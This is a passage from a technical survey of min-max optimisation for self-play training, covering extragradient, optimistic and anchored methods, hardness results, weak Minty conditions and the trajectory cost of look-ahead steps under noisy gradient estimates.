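f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6,

and describe its stationary point near (0.08, 0.4) as a desirable solution that a repelling cycle shields from the algorithms. However, the second derivative of f in y there is about +0.37, so the point is a local minimum of Player 2's payoff and not even a local saddle point. An algorithm that reaches it has escaped the cycle, but it hasn't found an equilibrium.

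Hsieh and colleagues found similar failures with Adam and with several methods that use second derivatives. Averaging the path didn't help, because the average could settle at a point that wasn't stationary. These games all have only two variables, and the researchers leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

### The hardness of finding a local solution

Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can efficiently avoid these failures in every game. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, define an approximate local solution as a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. Such a pair always exists if the allowed set is closed, bounded and convex and δ is below √(2ε/L). Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general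 game. Researchers widely believe that such problems have no efficient algorithm.

They also prove, without relying on this belief, that an algorithm that can only look up values and gradients of f needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, the dimension and the two constants that limit how fast f and its gradient change. Gradient descent needs only on the order of L/ε queries to find a local minimum of a single function. Minimisation is easier because the function value falls along the path, which measures progress and rules out cycles. In a game, one player's improvement undoes the other's, and the value can return to where it started.

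A global saddle point need not exist. For example, (x − y)² has none when both variables are between 0 and 1, because Player 1 always wants to match Player 2, who always wants to move away. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis prove that deciding whether even an approximate global solution exists is NP-hard.

Their proof of PPAD-hardness used joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and showed that such constraints can make even bilinear problems hard. Neither result applied directly to ordinary self-play, where each player chooses a policy freely. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each variable only has to lie between 0 and 1.

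Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria often rewarded one player for imitating the other, but in a zero-sum game the other player would then try to avoid being imitated. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game in which every solution solves either a hard circuit problem or, where the circuit part fails, a hard variational inequality embedded in the game.

These worst-case results are about specially constructed functions, so a particular game may be much easier. The local solutions are also a weak goal. For example, the point (−0.5, 0) in the two-peak game is a local solution because a sufficiently short move out of the valley gains less than ε.

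### The Minty condition

Researchers have therefore looked for conditions weaker than monotonicity that still guarantee convergence. One is the Minty condition, which requires a stationary point z* such that F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z. The same inequality defines coherent problems.

This condition also implies that, with x held at x*, Player 2's payoff never rises along any straight line away from y*. No opponent, near or far, can therefore do better than y* against x*. The same argument holds for Player 1, so z* is a true saddle point.

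*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) gives an algorithm that solves problems in this class to accuracy ε in time polynomial in the dimension and log(1/ε). Earlier algorithms that relied on the Minty condition alone needed time polynomial in 1/ε.

### The weak Minty condition

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, allow a limited violation:

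F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ −c|F(z)|² for every z,

where c ≥ 0 is a constant. A step against the field may now point away from z*, but only to a degree limited by the length of F. Their method, EG+, is extragradient with two different step sizes:

w = z − γF(z)

z⁺ = z − αF(w).

With γ = 1/L and α = 1/(2L), the trial step uses twice the step size of the actual update. For c below 1/(8L), the convergence proof shows that the smallest norm of F(w) seen in T steps shrinks like 1/√T, and that every limit point of the look-ahead points is stationary.

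A short calculation explains the two step sizes. When γ is at most 1/L, the Lipschitz condition gives |F(w) − F(z)| ≤ |F(z)|, and expanding the squares gives F(w) · F(z) ≥ ½|F(w)|². Since z = w + γF(z), the weak Minty condition at w gives

F(w) · (z − z*) ≥ (γ/2 − c)|F(w)|².

Substituting this into the squared distance after the update gives

|z⁺ − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − α(γ − 2c − α)|F(w)|².

The trial step must be long enough to outweigh the violation, and the update must be shorter than the trial step by more than 2c. With a trial step of γ = 1/L, both conditions can be met whenever c is below 1/(2L), four times the original limit. Pethick and colleagues prove convergence over this wider range, including for problems with constraints, and show that the range is the best possible for EG+ with this trial step.

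The limit point need not be a saddle point. With c > 0, Player 2's payoff may rise along a line leading away from y*, so the argument that rules out stronger opponents no longer works.

The two-peak game is far from satisfying the condition. At its only stationary point, (−0.5, 0), the condition holds only if c is at least 4, whereas 1/L is below 0.24. Replacing the term xy with sxy reduces the required c to 4/s², so within any bounded region a strong enough interaction between the players satisfies the condition, although y = 0 is still the bottom of the valley between the peaks.

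The weak Minty condition covers some reinforcement-learning games. In von Neumann's ratio game, a simple zero-sum Markov game, the payoff is the expected reward per round divided by the probability that the game stops. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an instance where the Minty condition fails but the weak version holds. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023) proposes another relaxation of the Minty condition for such games, after simulations converged even though the condition failed.

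### The negative comonotone condition

Lee and Kim, in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, use a stronger condition that compares every pair of points:

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ −c|F(z) − F(z′)|² for every z and z′.

Such a field may violate monotonicity between two points by at most an amount proportional to the squared change in F between them. When one of the points is stationary, this bound becomes the weak Minty condition. The condition can hold for a payoff that isn't convex-concave if the interaction between the players is strong compared with the curvature that breaks convex-concavity.

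Lee and Kim's method combines separate step sizes with anchoring. With β = 1/(k + 1) at step k, it computes

w = z + β(z₀ − z) − (1 − β)(1/L − 2c)F(z)

z⁺ = z + β(z₀ − z) − F(w)/L + 2c(1 − β)F(z).

For c below 1/(2L), the last iterate satisfies

|F(z_k)| ≤ 2|z₀ − z*| / ((1/L − 2c)k).

This extends the anchored method's 1/k rate from monotone fields to some non-monotone ones. The guarantee is again for a stationary point.

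Their test function shows how little that can mean in a game:

f(x, y) = −x²/6 + (2√2/3)xy + y²/6, with L = 1 and c = 1/3.

Plain extragradient diverges on this function for every step size. EG+ with γ = 1 multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1.22 per step when α = 1/2, but by 0.944 when α = 1/4, so it converges to (0, 0) with the smaller value. Lee and Kim's method also converges there. But f(x, 0) = −x²/6 and f(0, y) = y²/6, so either player would gain by moving away alone. The local gap is zero at (0, 0) even though the gain from a best response is unlimited.

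### Longer look-aheads

Fan, Li and Chen (2024), in *Weaker MVI Condition*, replace the single trial step with several gradient steps, then update from the original point using the gradient at the end of this path. With n trial steps of size 1/(nL), the method tolerates any c below

(1 − (1 + 1/n)^−n)/L.

The limit is 0.5/L for one step and 0.556/L for two, and it approaches 0.632/L as the number of steps n grows. 1/L can be regarded as the rough boundary for gradient methods, because at that value even the field F(z) = −Lz satisfies the condition, and its gradient steps lead straight away from the stationary point.

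Fan and colleagues also designed a version that keeps extending the trial path until further steps stop helping. In a two-variable test problem with two cycles, it broke out of the cycle in its first iteration and later converged, but it needed 30 trial steps in that iteration and 23 in each of the next four.

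## Where does the method lose samples in reinforcement learning?

When a formula gives the gradient, a look-ahead step requires one extra evaluation. In self-play, the training program has to estimate each gradient from games, so each look-ahead step needs an extra batch of games. An update with 30 look-ahead steps, the most that Fan and colleagues tested, would take 31 batches.

### The trajectory ledger

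Let m be the number of trajectories that the program plays to estimate a gradient. One batch between the current policies x and y gives both players' gradients, because every trajectory records both players' actions and rewards. Gradient descent-ascent needs only this batch. An extragradient update needs two:

1. The current policies x and y play m trajectories.
2. The program estimates both gradients and takes the trial step, which gives the look-ahead policies u and v.
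3. The look-ahead policies play m new trajectories.
4. The program estimates both gradients from the new games and applies them to x and y. It discards u, v and the first batch.

| Method | Batches played per round | Batches whose gradients the program applies and keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating descent-ascent | 2 | 2 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1 |
| Opponent-only look-ahead | 3 | 2 |

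In alternating descent-ascent, Player 2 takes a gradient step and keeps it, and Player 1 then responds to the new policy. The opponent-only version needs one batch for the trial steps and a separate batch for each player's update.

Zhong and colleagues argue that extragradient could be less efficient than choosing opponents from a population, because the trajectories collected for the trial step are discarded without improving the opponent. They didn't test this claim, as none of their experiments ran extragradient. Their matrix-game experiments used plain mirror descent as the baseline, and their other experiments used self-play against the latest, the best past or a random past opponent. Their own algorithm also plays games just to choose opponents, although they note that it could also use those games for one policy update.

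### Why the first batch can't serve twice

In supervised learning, training data such as photographs don't change with the network's parameters, so the program can use the same minibatch to compute the gradients at the current point and the look-ahead point. The second gradient requires more computation but no new data.

In reinforcement learning, the policies generate the data. Once the trial step has changed the policies, the old trajectories no longer occur with the right frequencies. The standard correction multiplies each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the new policies divided by its probability under the old ones. The game's own transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

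weight = product over all moves of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state).

In a two-player game, each player contributes such a product. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti et al., 2025) describes two difficulties with these weights.

The first problem with reusing old trajectories is the variance of their weights. Suppose a player chooses between two equally likely actions at every move, and the trial step raises the probability of one action to 0.55. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.1 or 0.9 at each move, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.01. A trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios, so if both players change this much, its mean square after 100 moves each is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. By a common rule of thumb, 2,120 reweighted trajectories are then worth about 290 fresh ones. After 1,000 moves each,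 the mean square is about 440 million and the old batch is useless. If the trial step raises the probability only to 0.505, the mean square after 100 moves each is 1.02, so reuse loses few samples when the steps are tiny and the games are short.

The second difficulty is that reusing trajectories can bias the estimate. The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the new policy is statistically independent of the trajectories, but extragradient computes the look-ahead policies from those same trajectories. For example, suppose a player earns 1 whatever it does and chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5. After one trajectory, a policy-gradient step of size 0.05 raises the probability of whichever action it chose to 0.6. The weight is 0.6/0.5, so the estimated reward of the new policy is 1.2 instead of 1. With m trajectories, the average bias in this example falls to 0.2/m.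 Reuse therefore works best with large batches or with a corrected estimator, such as the one Montenegro and colleagues developed for training a single agent.

### How the sampling error compares with the correction

Zhong and colleagues give a lemma for the size of a batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, every coordinate of the estimated gradient is within ε of its true value if

m ≥ (2R²B²/ε²) log(2d/δ),

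where R, B and d are the reward bound, the gradient bound and the number of parameters from their convergence theorem. With R = B = 1, ε = 0.1, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,120 trajectories per batch. An extragradient update therefore takes about 4,240.

These figures are right only for games with one move. The proof bounds a whole trajectory's contribution by RB, but the gradient estimate adds one such term for every move. With T moves, the worst-case contribution is T times larger and the required batch is T² times larger, so a game of 50 moves requires 5.3 million trajectories. The inequality behind the lemma covers the worst case, and batches in practice are much smaller. Zhong and colleagues used 32 trajectories in grid-world soccer and the board game Gomoku, 500 in simulated sumo wrestling and 1,024 in matrix games.

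The look-ahead helps by changing the gradient from F(z) to F(w). The length of this correction is at most ηL|F(z)|, where η is the step size. If ηL is 0.1 and the gradient has length 1, the correction is at most 0.1. In the one-move example, each coordinate of a trajectory's contribution has variance at most 1. Averaging 2,120 trajectories therefore leaves a typical error of at most 0.022 per coordinate, or about 0.69 in length over 1,000 coordinates. This sampling error can be about seven times as large as the correction. Reducing the error to 0.1 could take 100,000 trajectories per batch.

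A single update may therefore show no sign of the correction, but over many updates the errors partly cancel. In a bilinear game such as xy, the correction always points towards the saddle point, so its total over N updates grows in proportion to N, while the total of N independent errors grows only like √N. With the figures above, the two totals are equal after about 47 updates. This number rises as the players improve, because the correction shrinks with the gradient and the sampling error generally does not.

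The first batch also adds much less noise to the update than the second. An error in the first batch misplaces the look-ahead point, which changes the second gradient by at most ηL times the error, or a tenth of it here. An error in the second batch enters the update in full, as it would with plain gradient steps. The main drawback of the look-ahead is therefore the extra games it requires.

### When noise removes the faster rate

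With exact gradients, mirror-prox guarantees an averaged duality gap of order 1/T, against 1/√T for plain gradient steps. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2008), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, work out how much of this advantage survives noise. If the gradient estimates are correct on average and their errors have variance at most σ², then with a suitable constant step size the expected gap is at most the larger of

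7Ω²L/(4T) and 7Ωσ√(2/(3T)).

Ω measures the size of the strategy sets, and Ω²/2 is the largest divergence from the starting point. The first term is the fast rate for exact gradients. The second term is larger once T exceeds (3/32)(ΩL/σ)², which happens after 9 steps if ΩL is ten times σ and after about 940 if it is a hundred times σ. From then on, halving the bound takes four times as many steps, compared with twice as many for exact gradients.

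Larger batches postpone this point, but they don't reduce the number of trajectories needed. Suppose a gradient from a single trajectory has error variance s², so that a batch of m has variance s²/m. After N total trajectories, the program has taken N/(2m) steps, and the second term becomes about 8.1Ωs/√N, which depends on the total number of trajectories but not on the batch size.

Plain mirror descent with noisy gradients also has an error of order 1/√T for its average, and it uses one batch per step. Juditsky and colleagues compare the two guarantees for fields that need not be continuous. The constant for mirror-prox depends on how much the field varies over the strategy set, while the one for mirror descent depends on how large the field is. The difference matters when the field is large but nearly constant, but they say the two constants are typically of the same order. No other method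 can have a better guarantee in general, because every algorithm has an error of at least order L/T + σ/√T on some high-dimensional problems.

Juditsky and colleagues also allow for biased gradients. A bias of size μ raises the bound by up to 2μΩ, and this term doesn't shrink with more steps. The bias from reweighted trajectories could therefore limit the final accuracy however long training runs.

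### Bilinear games in which noisy extragradient fails

The bound of Juditsky and colleagues applies to averages on bounded strategy sets. For the last iterate, noise can remove convergence altogether. Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, construct games in which extragradient converges geometrically with full gradients and diverges geometrically with sampled ones. A simple case is

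f = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂,

where each sample reveals the gradient of only one of the two terms. The program draws one sample for the trial step and a second, independent sample for the update.

If both samples pick the same term, that pair of variables takes a proper extragradient step, and with η = 0.5 its squared distance to the solution is multiplied by 0.8125. If the samples differ, the updated pair has had no lookahead step, so it takes a plain gradient step and its squared distance is multiplied by 1.25. The two cases are equally likely, so the average factor is 1.031. Since each update changes only one of the two pairs, the total squared distance grows by about 1.6 per cent per step on average. For other step sizes the average growth factor is 1 + η⁴/4, so smaller steps slow the divergence but don't prevent it. In the larger games of this family, the method fails whenever a minibatch contains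 at most half of the data.

The noise in this example grows with the distance from the solution, and the sets are unbounded. Chavdarova and colleagues point out that on bounded sets the averaged iterates would converge, so their result doesn't contradict the bound for stochastic mirror-prox.

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, show that even small, bounded noise is enough to prevent convergence. They run extragradient on xy and add noise of variance σ² to one coordinate of each gradient. If D is the expected squared distance to the saddle point, one step of size η changes it to

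(1 − η² + η⁴)D + (1 + η²)η²σ².

The first term is the usual contraction and the second comes from the noise. If D is at least σ², substituting σ² for D shows that the new value is at least σ² + 2η⁴σ². If D is below σ², the new value is larger than D. The expected squared distance therefore never falls below σ², or below its starting value if that is smaller. This holds for every schedule of step sizes, including those that shrink to zero. In a simulation with steps of 1/t^0.6 at iteration t, the players kept circling.

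Hsieh and colleagues restore convergence by making the update step shrink faster than the trial step. If the two steps stay equal, the only way to lower the floor is to reduce the noise. Using a batch of m trajectories divides the noise variance σ² by m. With σ² = 1 for a single trajectory, getting within 0.1 of the saddle point takes at least 100 trajectories per batch, and getting within 0.01 takes at least 10,000.

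### Would sharing the sample help?

Both counterexamples use independent samples for the two steps, as reinforcement learning must unless it reweights old trajectories. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) attributes the failures to this independence. Extragradient works by approximating the proximal point method, and an iteration approximates a proximal step for a sample only when the trial step and the update both use that sample. In the two-term game above, sharing the sample would mean both steps used the same term, and the method would converge.

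Sharing isn't a general cure, though. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) proves that the last iterate can fail to converge with shared samples too, even when the steps shrink to zero. Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, find that neither choice is always better. Their example mixes two fields that average to the plain rotation of xy:

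- Sample 1 has a pull of strength ρ towards the origin and a rotation of strength 1 + ν.
- Sample 2 has a push of strength ρ away from the origin and a rotation of strength 1 − ν.

For small η, one step changes the expected squared distance by a fraction of about η²(3ρ² − 1 − ν²) with a shared sample and η²(ρ² + ν² − 1) with independent samples. When ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so only independent samples reduce this distance. When ρ = 0 and ν = 1.5, the signs are reversed, so only a shared sample reduces it.

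Yoon and Loizou also prove that the shared-sample version can converge to a point that isn't a solution, even on a bounded set, if no single Lipschitz constant covers all the samples. The independent version doesn't need this condition. In another problem they construct, the shared-sample version diverges even with the two-step-size rule that makes the independent version converge. So even if a program could freely replay the same games with new policies, extragradient's last iterate might not converge.

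### Last-iterate results from 2026

Several researchers have since obtained last-iterate guarantees under noise by changing the game slightly. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, run noisy extragradient on

f(x, y) + τ|x|²/2 − τ|y|²/2,

where τ is a small positive number. As with a constant anchoring pull, a larger τ draws the players in more strongly but moves the saddle point further from the original one.

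A rough calculation gives the best choice of τ. After T steps with well-chosen step sizes, the noise leaves the players at a distance of order σ/(τ√T) from the new saddle point, and the added terms contribute an error of order τ. These errors are of the same order when τ is about T^(−1/4), and the duality gap is then also of order T^(−1/4), which is the rate that Zheng and colleagues prove. If T isn't known in advance, τ has to shrink during training, and their rate for constrained problems slows to T^(−1/5). The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7).

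Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, reach the T^(−1/4) rate with constraints and without a known run length. Their method has no look-ahead step and instead takes one noisy gradient step of size proportional to t^(−3/4) at step t, plus a pull of order 1/t towards the starting point. On xy, a plain gradient step of size η increases the squared distance to the solution by a fraction η², which shrinks like t^(−3/2) with these step sizes. The pull shrinks more slowly, so it eventually outweighs this increase. Sohrabi and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of the same order for the length of F in problems without constraints, also with one new gradient per step and without growing batches.

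Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps at a rate of T^(−1/4), while the averaged strategies need about 100. Kim and Alacaoglu show that the last iterate can match the averaged rate of T^(−1/2) if the program can evaluate the same random sample at two points. They intend this version for optimisation problems with stored data. For learning in games, they recommend one gradient per step, because each round gives feedback only on the strategies the players used.

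Other 2026 results concern players who learn only from the rewards of their own actions, without seeing gradients. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves a rate of about T^(−1/4) in this setting, where T is the number of rounds. Earlier work on two-player zero-sum games had reached about T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) on average. If the players can also see each other's actions, the last iterate converges at about T^(−1/2), according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026). This matches the averaged rate in its dependence on T. A self-play program records both players' actions, so it has the information this result requires. But like the other convex-concave guarantees, this one doesn't extend to neural-network policies.

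### What the discarded step buys

The wasted-sample objection suggests an obvious change. If the first batch has already produced a stronger Player 2, the program could keep that policy and train Player 1 against it. The result is alternating descent-ascent, which on xy computes

y⁺ = y + ηx

x⁺ = x − ηy⁺.

Substituting these formulas shows that x² + y² + ηxy does not change from round to round. With η = 0.5, the players therefore stay on an ellipse around the saddle point and circle it forever. If they start from (1, 0), the ellipse is x² + y² + 0.5xy = 1, and their squared distance to the saddle point stays between 0.8 and 1.33.

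| Round | Alternating: new point | Alternating: squared distance | Extragradient: squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | (0.3125, 0.875) | 0.863 | 0.660 |
| 3 | (−0.203, 1.031) | 1.105 | 0.536 |
| 4 | (−0.668, 0.930) | 1.310 | 0.436 |

One coordinate exceeds 1, which matching pennies doesn't allow. Starting from (0.5, 0) instead halves every coordinate, so all are valid, and the players still circle.

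The first round is the same for both methods because Player 2 starts with a fair toss, which gives Player 1 no reason to move in the trial step. In later rounds, the two methods still use the same formula for Player 1, x − η(y + ηx). They differ only in Player 2's move. Alternating descent-ascent takes Player 2 to y + ηx. Extragradient returns Player 2 to y and applies the gradient against Player 1's look-ahead policy, which gives

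y + η(x − ηy) = y + ηx − η²y.

The extra term, −η²y, moves Player 2 back towards a fair toss. If the program keeps Player 2's first step, the update lacks this term and loses the convergence it provides.

Alternating descent-ascent keeps the step, but this doesn't save any trajectories either. Like extragradient, it plays two batches per round, because Player 1 can respond to the new Player 2 only after the two have played each other. With exact gradients and η = 0.5, extragradient takes 45 steps, or 90 batches, to cut the distance to a hundredth of its starting value. Alternating descent-ascent never cuts it that far. Zhong and colleagues describe self-play against the latest opponent, which circled in their matrix games, as essentially alternating descent-ascent.

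The discarded step also helps when gradients are noisy. Suppose each player's gradient estimate has variance s². On the unconstrained objective xy, the average value of x² + y² + ηxy then rises by 2η²s² per round of alternating descent-ascent, so the players drift outwards without limit. With the same noise, extragradient's expected squared distance from the origin settles at 2s²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is about 3.3s² for η = 0.5.

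This reply to the objection is strongest for games that mostly rotate, like xy. If each player's payoff also curves in its own strategy, plain gradient steps may converge, and the extra batch could instead be used for a second plain update. On x²/2 + xy − y²/2 with η = 0.5, two steps of gradient descent-ascent reduce the squared distance to the equilibrium to a quarter of its starting value. One extragradient step does the same with the same two batches, so the look-ahead has no advantage at this step size.

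The last iterate can also converge without a look-ahead. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study plain gradient steps with a pull towards the starting point that weakens over time, the method that Kim and Alacaoglu use with noisy gradients. Cai and Zheng prove that, with exact gradients, the tangent residual of the last iterate falls like 1/√T for all monotone Lipschitz problems, including those with constraints. Extragradient has a guarantee of the same order, but it needs two gradients per step, while the anchored method needs one.

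## How can the cost of the look-ahead be reduced?

Extragradient uses one batch of games to compute the look-ahead point, then discards the batch. The most direct way to avoid playing this extra batch is to compute the point from a gradient the program already has.

### The optimistic gradient method

The optimistic gradient method goes back to Popov's *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points* (1980). The Arrow–Hurwicz method is an older name for gradient descent-ascent. Update k computes

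w_k = P(z_k − ηF(w_{k−1}))

z_{k+1} = P(z_k − ηF(w_k)).

Extragradient uses F(z_k) in the first line, where this method uses F(w_{k−1}). The program already computed F(w_{k−1}) during the previous update, so each update needs only one new gradient. As *Stochastic Moving Anchor Algorithms and a Popov's Scheme with Moving Anchor* (2025) points out, the method evaluates gradients only at look-ahead points. In self-play, the look-ahead policies therefore play all the games.

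For example, we start at (1, 0) on f = xy with η = 0.4. The first update has no earlier look-ahead gradient to reuse, so we compute the gradient at the starting point, as extragradient would. The field there is (0, −1), which puts the look-ahead point at (1, 0.4). The field at that point is (0.4, −1), and using it to update (1, 0) gives (0.84, 0.4).

The second update starts from (0.84, 0.4) and reuses the field value (0.4, −1) to compute the look-ahead point (0.68, 0.8). The field there is (0.8, −0.68), so the new point is (0.52, 0.672).

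| Update | Look-ahead point | New point | Squared distance | Batches so far | Extragradient: squared distance | Extragradient: batches so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | (0.84, 0.4) | 0.866 | 2 | 0.866 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.68, 0.8) | (0.52, 0.672) | 0.722 | 3 | 0.749 | 4 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.944) | (0.142, 0.752) | 0.586 | 4 | 0.649 | 6 |
| 4 | (−0.235, 0.832) | (−0.190, 0.658) | 0.469 | 5 | 0.561 | 8 |

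With exact gradients, cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 43 batches. Extragradient takes 90 batches at η = 0.5 and 66 at η ≈ 0.71, its best step size for this game.

Without constraints, reusing the old gradient makes the look-ahead point 2z_k − z_{k−1}, so each player looks ahead by repeating its last move. Reuse also changes which opponent Player 1 faces, because Player 2's look-ahead strategy is now a step towards exploiting Player 1's previous look-ahead strategy rather than its current strategy. In the second update, a fresh gradient would have given Player 2 a look-ahead strategy of 0.736 instead of 0.8. The error in the old gradient is at most L times the distance between w_{k−1} and z_k, so it shrinks as the players' strategies converge.

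Old gradients also require smaller steps. In *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods*, Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2019) prove that the optimistic method converges for η below 1/(2L), half of Korpelevich's limit. On xy, where L is 1 and the proven limit is therefore 0.5, the method converges for any η below 1/√3, or about 0.58. The paper's error bound for the averaged look-ahead points has essentially the same form as extragradient's, D²/(2ηT). With the largest steps each proof allows, the optimistic method needs twice as many updates as extragradient for the same guarantee, but each update uses half as many gradients, so the total number of gradients is the same.

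In simulations with 1,000 variables per player, Hsieh and colleagues found that three one-gradient methods consistently beat extragradient for the same number of gradient evaluations. The three methods generate the same points if there are no constraints and the step size is constant. Jiang and Mokhtari extended the optimistic method to general Bregman divergences, which gives it a counterpart to mirror-prox with the same order of convergence.

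This remedy is easy to apply to policies trained from trajectories. The program needs no importance weights and stores one gradient estimate, which takes as much memory as the policies' parameters. Researchers have also used optimistic updates to train language models from preferences.

### One gradient per update, with noise

Noise doesn't remove the saving, but it doesn't go away either. For strongly monotone fields, Hsieh and colleagues use steps that shrink like c/t and prove that the last iterate's expected squared distance to the solution is at most about

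6c²σ² / ((μc − 1)t),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, μ is the strong-monotonicity constant and c is above 1/μ. The best choice is c = 2/μ, which gives 24σ²/(μ²t).

If the field is only monotone, the standard guarantee is for the average of the iterates, with an error bound that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. *Popov Mirror-Prox Method for Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves this rate for the mirror-descent version with step sizes of c/√(t + 1), which the user can set without knowing the problem's constants. The two-gradient method converges at a rate of the same order, so the saving is at most a constant factor.

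In bilinear games, the last iterate still doesn't converge. If each gradient estimate on xy has independent noise with total variance σ², the expected squared distance of the optimistic method settles at

σ²(1 − η²)/(1 − 3η²).

This is close to σ² for small η, as it is for extragradient. However, the optimistic method saves enough games to double the batch size, which halves σ².

Hsieh and colleagues also prove a local result for non-monotone problems. Suppose the field behaves like a strongly monotone one near a solution. If the players start close enough to that solution, they stay nearby with high probability and converge at the 1/t rate. This result could apply to some neural-network games, but not to those whose field purely rotates near the solution.

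### A long look-ahead and a short update

In *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, Hsieh and colleagues address the noise itself by using EG+ with estimated gradients and making the look-ahead step γ longer than the update step η. On xy, each update reduces the squared distance to the saddle point by a fraction of about 2γη, while noise adds about η²σ². If γ stays fixed, halving η halves this reduction but cuts the added noise to a quarter.

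The same idea works with one gradient per update, if the program places the look-ahead point with the previous look-ahead gradient. For noisy xy, we can calculate the long-run behaviour of both versions:

| Method | γ | η | Batches per update | Factor on squared distance, without noise | Level at which noise stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.813 | 1.67σ² |
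| Extragradient | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.067σ² |
| Optimistic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.800 | 1.62σ² |
| Optimistic | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.055σ² |

Shortening extragradient's update step from 0.5 to 0.05 makes it about four times slower but lowers the noise level by a factor of 25. With equal look-ahead and update steps, the same reduction would require batches 25 times as large. The optimistic version does about as well with half the games.

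Shrinking both steps at different speeds can remove the remaining error. Hsieh and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 when the look-ahead step γ and the update step η satisfy three conditions: γη sums to infinity, and η² and γ²η have finite sums. Equal steps cannot satisfy all three. In their simulation on noisy xy, look-ahead steps of 1/t^0.1 and updates of 1/t^0.9 converged. Their theorem covers unconstrained monotone problems and some non-monotone ones.

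The convergence rate depends on the problem. For monotone problems with a linear field, the look-ahead step γ can stay constant while the update step η shrinks like 1/t, and the expected squared distance from the solutions shrinks at the same rate. For nonlinear fields whose length grows at least in proportion to the distance from the solutions, the proven rate is 1/t^(1/3). In a strongly convex-concave test game, convergence depended almost entirely on the update step, so the longer look-ahead made little difference.

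In tests by Sohrabi and colleagues, however, extragradient with unequal steps barely moved closer to the solution. They ran several methods on noisy xy, starting from (1, 1), with a noise variance of 0.25 in each coordinate and 1,000 gradient evaluations. Their own anchored method, which uses one gradient per update, ended with a residual nearly ten times smaller than any competitor's.

The choice of schedule may explain much of this difference. In the same game, a constant look-ahead step of 0.5 with updates of 2/(t + 4) should reduce the mean squared distance from 2 to about 0.005 within 1,000 gradients. Good schedules depend on L and on how strongly the players interact, and neither is known in self-play.

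In reinforcement learning, unequal steps require only gradient estimates that are correct on average. Each update still uses the same number of batches, but the batches no longer have to keep getting larger.

### Updating only some of the players

Jelassi and colleagues reduce the number of gradients in games with n players. Each update has two parts:

1. Draw b players at random, estimate their gradients and move only them to their look-ahead strategies.
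2. Draw b players again, estimate their gradients at the look-ahead point and apply them from the original point.

Multiplying each gradient by n/b keeps the estimates correct on average. An update needs 2b single-player gradients instead of 2n.

The theory covers convex games, in which each player's loss is convex in its own strategy and some further conditions hold. After k single-player gradients, the error of ordinary extragradient includes a noise term of order nσ√(Ω/k), where Ω measures the size of the strategy sets. Player sampling multiplies this term by √(b/n). With two players and b = 1, the factor is 0.71, so when noise dominates, player sampling needs half as many gradients to reach the same accuracy.

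For smooth games, this result also requires the program to store each player's latest gradient and use it to correct for the players left out. The part of the error that doesn't come from noise then grows by a factor of √(n/b), so sampling helps only after enough steps.

In random convex games with 5 and 50 players, sampling players usually sped up convergence, and smaller subsets worked better as the noise increased. Ordinary extragradient worked better with exact gradients. In games with 50 players and strong rotation, sampling helped only at high noise.

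Jelassi and colleagues also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, choosing players in a fixed cycle instead of at random. In this alternating form of the opponent-only look-ahead, the detector takes a trial step and the generator updates against it, then the two swap roles. The generators trained faster than with ordinary extragradient and reached a better Fréchet distance, averaged over five runs. Choosing players at random performed poorly. The theory does not guarantee that the cycle converges.

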